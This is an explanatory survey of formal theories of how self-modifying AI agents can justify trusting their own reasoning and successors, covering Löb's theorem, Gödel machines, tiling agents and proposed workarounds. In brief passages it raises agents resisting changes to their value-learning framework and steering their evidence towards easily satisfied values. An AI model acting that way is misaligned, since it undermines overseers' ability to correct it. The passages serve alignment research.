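# How self-modifying agents can justify their own reasoning and values: formal accounts and their critics

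## What does it mean for an agent to justify its own reasoning?

A self-modifying agent is a system that can change its own future reasoning, beliefs or goals. Suppose an agent orders stock for a chain of food shops based on forecasts from a component that analyzes past sales, and it can replace this forecaster with a new one. Whether it should do so depends on how accurate the new forecaster would be next month, but the agent has only its current forecaster to predict that. If the current forecaster gives too much weight to last week's sales, it will probably also give too much weight to how the new one performed last week.

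People face much the same problem when they ask whether their own judgement is sound, and philosophers worked on it long before anyone applied it to machines. The answer has greater consequences for a self-modifying agent, because if it judges its reasoning to be worse than some alternative, it can adopt the alternative and reason that way from then on. The formal theory of these agents is about when such a judgement is justified.

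### The basic terms

An agent, in this theory, is anything that picks actions based on its beliefs and goals. The usual model represents the goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For the stock agent, the number might be revenue minus the cost of the food thrown away. The beliefs start from a prior, the probabilities the agent assigns before seeing any evidence. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own later decision procedure, beliefs or values. A successor is either the later version of the agent or a separate new agent that it builds. The theory treats both alike because the earlier agent has to evaluate in advance actions that its successor will choose.

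Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use "trust" in a narrower sense than usual. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This depends on which modifications are possible. An agent might not want to change its successor's forecasting but still want to rewrite the successor's spending limits. An agent can also trust a successor it expects to do badly, if it sees no change that would help.

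Demski and colleagues derive the notion of tiling from trust. A property tiles when an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its successors, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. A single property seldom tiles on its own. Suppose the stock agent keeps honest accounts only because it checks its books carefully. Any argument that its honesty will last then depends on the careful checking lasting too. For this reason, Demski and colleagues prefer to ask whether a whole agent design tiles.

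In mathematics, a fixed point of a procedure is an input that the procedure returns unchanged. For example, 1 is a fixed point of squaring because 1 squared is 1. Similarly, a standard of good reasoning is a fixed point if an agent that uses it to judge standards of reasoning approves of that same standard. Much of the theory concerns which fixed points exist and whether they are good.

An agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Marcello Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reason for it in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research programme for the institute. If a parent could work out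 every action of its successor, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. The parent therefore cannot check a smarter successor by running through the situations it might meet and seeing what it would do in each. The agenda contrasts an artificial commander, which has to run an entire war and find strategies nobody expected, with a military drone, which engineers might be able to show obeys its rules of engagement using existing tools.

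An agent's trust in its successor has to rest on general facts about the successor, such as how it reasons and what it aims at. The successor will often reason in much the same way as the agent that built it, so that agent cannot judge the successor's reasoning without also judging its own.

### The regress of justification

Whatever standard a reasoner uses to check its reasoning, it can ask what justifies that standard. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, illustrates this regress of justification with the belief that the Sun will rise tomorrow. The Sun has risen on thousands of earlier days, but that is a reason to expect it tomorrow only if the future resembles the past. Someone asked to defend that assumption may appeal to stable laws of physics, and then to Occam's razor, the rule of using the simplest theory that fits the facts. Occam's razor has worked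 well so far, but that supports using it tomorrow only if, again, the future resembles the past.

Probability theory does not end the regress. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has drawn nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and a reasoner wants the chance that the next one is red. If the urn-maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red on every draw, the answer is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven red and four white remain, and the answer is 7/11. Both calculations follow the same rules for updating on evidence and differ only in their priors. Red draws make further red draws more likely under the first prior and less likely under the second. The reasoner could treat the two accounts of the urn as rival hypotheses and weigh them against each other, but it would need a further prior to do so.

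One response is for the reasoner to stop at chosen foundations, perhaps the laws of logic and a particular prior, and exempt them from question. This appeals to agent designers because they know how a part will behave if no action can change it. The philosophical objection is that if one assumption needs no justification, it is unclear why others do. The practical objection is that a mistake in the exempt part stays there. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that is uncertain about morality and learns from observation can correct its moral opinions, but it would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework it learns through, even if that framework were flawed.

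The opposite response is to let the chain of reasons continue forever. Every reason is then open to examination, but a finite reasoner can never finish examining them all. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, doubts that the chain would get far. People have only a few kinds of sources for their beliefs, such as perception, memory, introspection and reasoning, so anyone who tried to defend each source with another would soon return to one they had already used.

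Yudkowsky continues to examine every assumption, including Occam's razor and the reliability of his own brain, using his current reasoning because he has nothing else to use. Trusting a computer program instead of his brain would not help, because his brain would have to decide to trust the program. He asks how well Occam's razor has worked, whether the universe looks like a place where it would work, and which problems his brain handles badly. If a principle does poorly, he changes it and then re-examines everything with the revised set. He does not think this process could start from outside his existing reasoning, because a listener with no rules of inference, such as a rock, could not follow any argument for adopting them.

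Bad reasoners can also justify their reasoning circularly. Yudkowsky imagines minds that consider simpler theories less likely and expect an event less the more often it has happened. Their predictions keep failing, but when asked why they still reason this way, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" This is a good argument by their own standards.

Yudkowsky replies with a causal argument. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. No process connects the writing with helium, so the statement about helium could be true only by luck. Human habits of inference do have a causal connection to the world, since natural selection would quickly have removed creatures that learned backwards from experience. This is a weak answer to a thoroughgoing sceptic, because the evidence for natural selection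 comes from the very habits in question. Yudkowsky accepts this and says he is trying to get things right, not to persuade an ideal philosopher who starts from nothing. He also offers no test for distinguishing sound circular reasoning from vicious circular reasoning, and only hopes that common sense will do it. The evolutionary part of his reply applies poorly to an agent that somebody built. Such an agent may start running with a backwards prior that nothing has weeded out, so any assurance that it doesn't have one must come from its builders.

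### The charge of circularity

Epistemologists have worked out more exactly what is and is not wrong with using a source of belief to support its own reliability. Alston's main example is sense perception. Someone at a kitchen window believes there is a goldfinch outside, and a second person goes and looks to check. Using a camera would not change the situation much, because someone has to look at the photograph. Suppose that after many such checks, 97 per cent of the beliefs prove correct and the investigators conclude that perception is reliable.

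The investigators could gather their premises only by relying on perception. Alston calls such an argument epistemically circular because it defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source. It is not logically circular, his term for arguing "p, therefore p", because the conclusion does not appear among the premises.

Alston holds that an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. He separates being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. If a perceptual belief is justified simply because it arose from experience in the right way, with no strong reason against it, then the person at the window did not first have to establish that perception is reliable. Their perceptual beliefs can therefore serve as premises that support the conclusion. But the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person will doubt the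 premises too. It also cannot provide what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which the reasoner defends by argument every premise used at any stage. Someone who attempts that will soon need the reliability of perception as an explicit premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

Many philosophers find this too generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. It also gives a sharper example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no evidence of that. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes from the reading that the tank is full, and she records that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such entries, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step uses a reliable process,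 so a theory on which reliability is enough for knowledge implies that she now knows this, which almost nobody wants to accept. The obvious fix is to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. But if the same requirement applies to every source, a reasoner has nowhere to begin. This is an ancient sceptical problem known as the problem of the criterion.

Roxanne's check is worthless because it could not have revealed a fault in the gauge. She took both columns of her notebook from the gauge, so a broken one would have produced the same perfect record. The stock agent would make the same mistake if its forecaster supplied both the forecasts and the estimates of what the shops had sold. If the sales figures come from the tills, the forecaster can fail the check. The agent's reasoning is still circular, because it has to trust the tills and its own arithmetic,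 but the check now provides some evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

### A method that recommends itself, and one that recommends its rival

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) gives the clearest treatment of what self-approval is worth. An inductive method is a systematic way of setting degrees of belief from evidence. It lets one estimate any quantity, including the accuracy of inductive methods, by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results. A method recommends any method that, by its estimates, is at least as accurate as every other. Lewis calls a method immodest if it recommends itself. Immodesty does not require high confidence. A method that estimates its own error rate at one half is still immodest if it estimates that every rival's error rate is at least as high.

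The methods he studies come from Rudolf Carnap and differ only in a number, λ, which measures caution. Suppose things are either red or white. After seeing n things, r of them red, the method with caution λ assigns a probability of (r + λ/2)/(n + λ) to the next thing being red. It is as if the reasoner had begun with λ imaginary observations, split evenly between red and white. With λ = 2, this yields the 4/11 of Yudkowsky's first urn. With λ = 0, the reasoner projects the proportion seen so far.

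Lewis measures accuracy by the squared error of a method's estimates of the true proportions. Let Q be the sum of the squares of those proportions, which is 1 if everything has the same colour and 1/2 if the two colours are evenly split. The most accurate λ is then (1 − Q)/(Q − 1/2). This is 0 in a uniform world, so the best method there adopts the observed proportions at once. As the split approaches even, λ grows without limit and the best method gives observations less and less weight. A reasoner does not know Q, so it has to use the value its current method leads it to expect.

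The smallest case is a world of two balls, one of which has turned out to be red. Someone who uses λ = 2 gives the other ball a probability of 2/3 of being red. The expected value of Q is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 5/6. The λ with the best estimated accuracy is then (1/6)/(1/3), or 1/2, which is less cautious than the λ used to make the estimate. A reasoner that adopts the new value and repeats the calculation gets the following sequence.

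| λ in use | Probability that the other ball is red | λ recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 1/5 | 11/12 | 1/11 |
| 1/11 | 23/24 | 1/23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each switch halves the remaining doubt. The only fixed point is λ = 0, which makes the reasoner certain of the second ball's colour after seeing one ball. Lewis proves more generally that, for any sample, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest (best by its own estimates) under this measure, and that this method is λ = 0 when the sample is empty or all of one kind. Nobody should use λ = 0 in these cases, yet a reasoner who starts with a sensible method and keeps switching to whichever method the current one estimates to be best will arrive at it.

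Lewis considers self-approval necessary for an acceptable method, but not sufficient. He agrees that the test is easy to pass, and repeats a joke about a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But a method that fails the test can't be trusted completely, just as readers couldn't completely trust a consumer magazine that advised them to buy a competing magazine instead. Someone who trusts a method that recommends a rival, and who wants accuracy, ought to switch to the rival, and to keep switching until some method recommends itself. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, a later reply to a critic, he again describes immodesty as a condition of stable trust.

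Lewis blames the measure of accuracy for the embarrassing λ = 0. He considers counting only the errors a reasoner could still make given what it has seen, but finds that λ = 0 still wins when the reasoner has seen nothing. He would sooner give up this type of squared error, or look beyond Carnap's family of methods, than give up the requirement. That seems right, but a reasoner that rejects a measure because the winner looks absurd is relying on a judgement about absurdity that the measure did not supply, and this judgement is also open to question. Lewis's procedure here is close to Yudkowsky's loop.

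### Proofs, choices and values

Lewis's argument applies to actions as well as estimates. Demski and colleagues remark that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different decision theory is in some sense inconsistent. This is also a practical defect for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the agent may actually switch. What the agent has to approve of depends on which part of itself is in question.

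An agent may ask whether it can trust its own proofs. If it acts only on what it can prove, it would like to accept a successor that works the same way, but to do so it needs to infer that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to that inference, so the agent may be unable to approve even an exact and faultless copy of itself.

An agent may also ask whether it can trust its future choices. It uses probabilities and a utility function to compare leaving its later self free to choose with binding that self in advance. The later self will know more, which is a reason to leave it free. But it may also follow a decision rule or pursue goals that the earlier self would not endorse.

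The hardest question is whether an agent can trust the way it learns what to value. An agent that forecasts sales badly will eventually see that its forecasts don't match actual sales. When an agent revises its standard for a good outcome, it is much less clear what observation could show that the revision was a mistake. An agent with some influence over its own evidence could also steer towards values that are easy to satisfy. Demski proposes that an agent should keep learning at every level, including how to learn and how to judge learning, and he calls this normativity.

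## Why can an agent not prove that its own proofs are trustworthy?

Proof seems to be the safest starting point for an agent's trust in itself. A correct proof from true premises always has a true conclusion, while even a well-reasoned forecast can be wrong, and a short program can check each step of a proof. An agent that acted only on proofs might therefore expect to be able to accept a successor that does the same. Whether it can depends on what its proof system can prove about itself.

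### Systems that describe their own proofs

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

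The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the basic theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2, …. Its sentences are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to make some of them describe proofs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, he gave every formula a code number, and proofs can have codes too. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so some arithmetical formula holds exactly when the number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x. The claim that such a p exists is the provability predicate. Logicians write □A for the sentence in a system T's own language that expresses "A is provable", and T ⊢ A for the statement, made from outside T, that T proves A.

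A system T that can express □A can also state that its proofs of A are reliable, using the sentence □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"). If T is sound, this sentence is true for every A, so one might expect T to prove every instance.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result:

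If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

So T proves "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it already proves A, in which case the implication adds nothing. This settles Henkin's question. His sentence B is equivalent to □B, so T proves □B → B and therefore B.

Löb's proof needs three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, T can confirm that it does.
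- **D2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 again, now as a theorem of T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which Gödel's coding makes possible. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. If A is "the shops never run out of bread", then L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, the shops never run out of bread". Every line below is a theorem of T.

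1. L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.

Nothing so far depends on whether T trusts its proofs. Now suppose that T also proves □A → A.

7. □L → A, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. L, because line 7 is what L is equivalent to.
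9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument proves A from the supposition that a proof of A would be reliable. It uses no information about bread.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the false sentence 0 = 1. T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, so the sentence "T is consistent" can be written ¬□(0 = 1). Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved this implication, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

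Even if arithmetic could prove the sentences it fails to prove here, the proofs would probably give us little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that says it is consistent. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, however, describes these sentences as ones that would massively increase our confidence in arithmetic. They matter to a self-modifying agent because it needs them as steps in an argument about its successor.

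### A machine that rewrites itself on proof

The best-known design for an agent of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the machine's expected reward over the rest of its lifetime, taking into account the time spent searching for proofs.

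The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

When the machine finds one, it runs the new program, which may overwrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. Small rewrites should often be easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving at once and working out the details later is better than planning further.

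Schmidhuber's optimality theorem covers any utility function the axioms can express, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Any rewrite the machine makes is then "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the option to keep searching already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The proof that justifies a rewrite must also account for all the later rewrites the new program might make. Schmidhuber therefore thinks that changes to how the machine rewrites itself need no separate check.

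This result is narrower than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It shows that a rewrite is better than waiting, not that the new program is the best one possible. It also requires more than consistent axioms. The rewrite is only guaranteed to be better if the target theorem is true, and consistent axioms can have false theorems. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains so after one adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, because by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot refute that axiom. The optimality theorem therefore depends on the machine's axioms being sound, at least for claims about utility, and Schmidhuber supplies that assumption from outside the machine.

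The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some contrived environments it would never prove a target theorem. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks people could hardly do better at finding improvements that nobody can prove useful. His answer is reasonable if the unprovable improvements are obscure, but some of them are very ordinary rewrites that an agent could want.

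### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied an agent that acts only after proving, in a system T, that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor counts as an action, so the agent needs such a proof before building one. They found that the most straightforward version of this agent cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T.

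Suppose the stock agent's goal for the day is to keep an empty cold store with room for 500 crates from overflowing. It wants to hand the day's order to a faster successor, which will order nothing unless it has a proof in T that the order fits. The parent cannot tell what the successor will order, because that depends on forecasts the parent is too slow to make. Let Fits(b) mean "an order of b crates fits in the store". The parent would like to argue in T as follows.

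1. For every b, if the successor orders b crates, then □Fits(b). The parent learns this by reading the successor's code.
2. For every b, □Fits(b) → Fits(b).
3. For every b, if the successor orders b crates, then Fits(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. If the parent builds the successor, the store does not overflow. This follows from line 3, because ordering nothing is also safe.

Line 2 is the claim that whatever T proves about orders is true, and it is the only support for the step from line 1 to line 3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 for a particular b only if T also proves that b crates fit. T can prove this for 300 crates. But if T proved line 2 for every b, it would also prove that 900 crates fit, and simple arithmetic in T shows that they don't. A consistent T therefore does not prove line 2 for every b, so the parent cannot complete the argument, a problem known as the Löbian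 obstacle.

The parent doesn't have this difficulty with orders it places itself. Once it has proved Fits(300), it has that sentence as the last line of its proof and can act on it. But it knows only that the successor will have some proof, and T gives it no general way to infer that a statement is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. This holds even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

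The obstacle blocks one kind of argument, but a parent may have others. If the successor's code contained a fixed limit of 500 crates, the parent could read the limit and approve the successor without relying on its proofs. But this works only when the parent can say in advance which actions are acceptable, and the Vingean principle is about successors that will find good actions their parents could not have listed.

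The same obstacle arises without an all-or-nothing goal. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows it for an agent that compares expected utilities in an uncertain environment. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests actions. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. Someone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback, by its own measure of expected utility, because it either uses the fallback or takes an action that T has proved to be at least as good.

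To approve a successor with the same design, the agent has to repeat that reasoning inside T, which again requires the premise that T's proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this premise, it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be the worst policy available, which is absurd because it was chosen for its safety.

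Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine meets the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't establish that a rewritten version of itself with the same axioms will produce reliable proofs. They add that the machine also has to show that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, which means remaining a Gödel machine whose consistency it cannot prove. If its axioms were inconsistent, they would prove anything, and the machine might happen to accept a proof in favour of the best possible policy. However unlikely that is, the machine cannot rule it out, so it can't prove that any rewrite beats carrying on. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to justify a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. On this argument even that rewrite is in doubt, because the old and new machines might find different proofs later.

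This also weakens Schmidhuber's comparison with people. A person who believes that T is sound can easily see that an exact copy of a T-based agent is as safe as the original. But that conclusion relies on the soundness of T, which T itself cannot prove.

### Trust that runs out

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but it allows a stronger system to prove that a weaker one's proofs are trustworthy. The simplest repair uses this. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version, taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that starts with T₀ = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ has all the axioms of T₀ and, for each statement, the further axiom that the statement is true if T₀ proves it. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. All of these systems are consistent if one accepts ZFC together with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a certain kind of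 very large infinite set.

Suppose the stock agent reasons in T₇ and its successor in T₆. Line 2 of the parent's argument is now the claim that what T₆ proves about orders is true. This is an axiom of T₇, so the parent can approve the successor. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on until the seventh rewrite produces an agent that uses T₀. T₀ has no such axiom for any system in the chain, so the same argument cannot justify an eighth rewrite.

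Starting higher only postpones this. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone is also a choice of successor, so an agent would use up a step each time it acted, even if it never changed its code. At one decision a second, a million steps would last less than twelve days. Starting with an infinite system that contains every Tₙ doesn't help either. That system can prove each Tₙ trustworthy, but the agent still has to give its successor a particular one, which leaves only finitely many steps. Mathematicians can extend the chain beyond the finite levels, using labels called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals comes to an end.

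Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each height separately, that the player eventually beats a hydra of that height. It cannot prove in a single statement that the player wins at every height, but a system one step up the chain can, because it assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that moves down a step to get a trustworthy successor gives up results of this kind, even though it rewrites itself in order to improve.

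### Is the obstacle only about proof?

A common objection is that no sensible agent would insist on proof. Engineers don't prove that a new forecaster will work before they install it. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile. In the cold store, suppose the parent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that T will prove an oversized order fits. It can weigh that risk against the benefit of a faster successor and go ahead. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the parent never claims to have proved line 2.

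Probabilities help an agent avoid the obstacle, however, only if they let it act on an unproved claim about its successor's reasoning. Schmidhuber answers doubts about proof in an uncertain world by adding the axioms of probability, so that the machine can prove theorems about expected reward, but the machine still accepts nothing without a proof. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also reasons about expected utility, and it meets the obstacle anyway.

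Because ethical properties of AI systems are hard to prove, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. Hibbard also argues that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems with finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. But finite resources alone would not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory. An agent that could settle every question by checking a finite list of cases might avoid the obstacle, but it would then be checking its successor's actions one by one, which it is assumed to be unable to do.

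Researchers who study proof-based agents mostly accept the premise of the objection. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a later survey by Fallenstein and Soares, grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It defends the approach on the grounds that proof seemed the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in general terms. In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares say that logic is poorly suited to describing the physical world but well suited to describing source code. An agent that wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use proof to establish it.

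Their more serious reply is that a related difficulty appears without any formal proof. Imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have good reason to think it will still get pressed, so waiting seems fine. The next day it reasons the same way, and so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The agent goes wrong because it relies on its later self's judgement, and it could do that with probabilities as easily as with proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that used probabilities to get around Löb's theorem, and it had almost the same problem.

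## Can a different logic restore an agent's trust in its successors?

The stock agent could not approve its successor because it needed the premise that whatever T proves about orders is true, and Löb's theorem prevents a consistent T from proving that about itself. The chain T₇, T₆, T₅ and so on supplied the premise but ran out after seven rewrites. Researchers have tried to extend trust indefinitely by rearranging the chain, replacing truth with something weaker, changing the rules for knowledge, or changing what the parent has to prove.

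### A chain with no last system

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions in which trust can continue through any number of successors. Soares (2013) explains both in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*. In the first, which is Herreshoff's, T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on, so no agent reaches a last system.

The simplest version gives each Tₙ the axiom □ₙ₊₁φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Tₙ₊₁". This version is inconsistent. The systems differ only in their subscripts, and T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every subscript in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. So T₀ proves that whatever is provable in T₀ is provable in T₁ and therefore, by T₀'s axioms, true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every sentence.

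Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to the axiom. Let ψ(n) say that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a set theory much stronger than arithmetic. The axiom becomes

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Any of these systems can check ψ(n) for a particular n by decoding the number, so each system can trust the next. But moving every proof up a level requires a single proof that ψ(n) holds for all n. That amounts to proving the consistency of ZF, which T₀ is too weak to do.

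Soares also sketches why the repaired chain is consistent. If T₀ proved a contradiction, the fault would have to lie in something T₀ accepted because T₁ had proved it, since the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are true. The fault in T₁'s proof would have to come from T₂, and so on forever. That could happen only if ψ(n) held at every level, which would make ZF consistent. This argument can be carried out in a system slightly stronger than arithmetic, so if T₀ proved a contradiction, that system could prove that ZF is consistent. It is too weak to do that, so T₀ is consistent.

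The chain has the strange side effect that T₀ proves ZF inconsistent. T₀ can prove that if ψ(n) held for every n, the old inconsistency would return. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction, even though it can refute any particular candidate for that n. An agent that reasoned in T₀ would be sure that a computer searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually stop, and the agent might pay to have the search run. Soares suggested a milder condition to replace ψ, but later found that this condition made the systems inconsistent.

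How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. A consistent system that contains arithmetic cannot prove a false claim of the form "every n passes this check", such as "the store never overflows". If some n failed, the system could carry out the check and contradict itself. It can, however, prove a false claim that some n passes, such as "someone eventually presses the button". In a comment on a later forum post, Soares notes that a related construction, the consistency waterfall, trusts its own soundness only for goals of the first kind.

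### An unknown number of safe steps

The other construction, Benya Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, uses one system for every generation. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. Soares calls it the "number of ineffable mystery". The enlarged system Tκ has a new axiom for each φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ with κ − 1 in place of κ).

Here □ means "provable in Tκ". If κ is positive, then whatever Tκ proves is true once one lowers κ by 1.

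These axioms are consistent because they are true whatever whole number κ stands for, which can be shown by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms require only that these theorems be true with κ lowered to n, so the axioms are true in that case too.

Suppose each agent running the cold store acts only if it has proved in Tκ that the store will not overflow during the κ days starting with the day of the action. An agent that finds no such proof permanently stops ordering, which is also safe. On Monday the parent orders nothing and considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule from Tuesday. It reasons in Tκ as follows.

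1. The store does not overflow on Monday, because nothing arrives.
2. If the successor places an order on Tuesday, then Tκ proves that the order keeps the store safe for the κ days from Tuesday. The parent learns this from the successor's code.
3. If κ = 0, the parent has no days to guarantee.
4. If κ > 0, the new axiom applies to line 2, so the order keeps the store safe for the κ − 1 days from Tuesday.
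5. Monday and the κ − 1 days from Tuesday make up the κ days from Monday, so handing over satisfies the parent's own rule.

In line 4 the parent loses a day of the successor's guarantee, but what remains is long enough because that guarantee ends a day later than the one the parent needs. On Tuesday the successor can approve a third agent for Wednesday using the same proof with every date moved one day later. All three agents reason in Tκ, so none is weaker than its parent.

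The designers can conclude more than the agents can. A theorem of Tκ is true whichever number κ stands for, so the designers know that the store is safe for any number of days. The agents know only that it is safe for κ days, and they cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

Soares considers both constructions technical victories but would not use either system as a real agent's beliefs. He doubts that anyone can say what κ represents to the agent, or what it would mean to believe Tκ. He later added that these agents think they might become inconsistent after step κ and don't mind, because they don't care about the world after that. The designer also has to divide the goal into time steps. "Keep the store safe each day" divides easily, but "press the button at some point" does not, and Soares connects this difficulty with the procrastination paradox. He says Fallenstein had a stronger version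 that could handle a task with no fixed deadline, as long as the agent eventually chose one.

Little of this work has reached software. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined a paper that implemented a reflection principle in HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use. Self-updating programs motivated the paper, but the reviewer noted that it did not work through a concrete example of one. The reviewer also found no sign of an executable checker for the embedded proofs, which such a program would seem to need.

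### Assertible instead of true

Most of Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) is about a simpler case than a successor. Suppose the stock agent has an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same system T. The assistant reports a proof that 300 crates fit. The agent now knows □Fits(300), but its own rules require it to fetch the proof and check every line before ordering, even though it knows the check will succeed.

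Letting the agent accept □A wherever it would accept A works for the assistant's report, but Weaver gives cases where it doesn't help. The agent may prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. It may also prove that every instance of a rule is provable without being able to prove the rule. For example, T can prove that for each number g, T proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. This is because if g codes no such proof, T can confirm that by a short calculation, and if g does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency.

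Weaver's remedy is a new predicate for "A is assertible", written ■A here to distinguish it from □A. It means that A has a perfect rational justification of any kind, not necessarily a proof in a particular formal system. The capture axiom is A → ■A, and other axioms let ■ distribute over "and", "or" and "for every n". Weaver omits the release principle, ■A → A, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification, including those that used the principle. He also does not assume that either a sentence or its negation holds when the sentence contains ■.

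A version of the liar paradox shows why the logic must drop release. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible." If L were true, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L, so L is false. With release, every assertible sentence would be true, so L, being false, could not be assertible. But then L would be true, which is a contradiction. Without release, the argument shows only that L is false.

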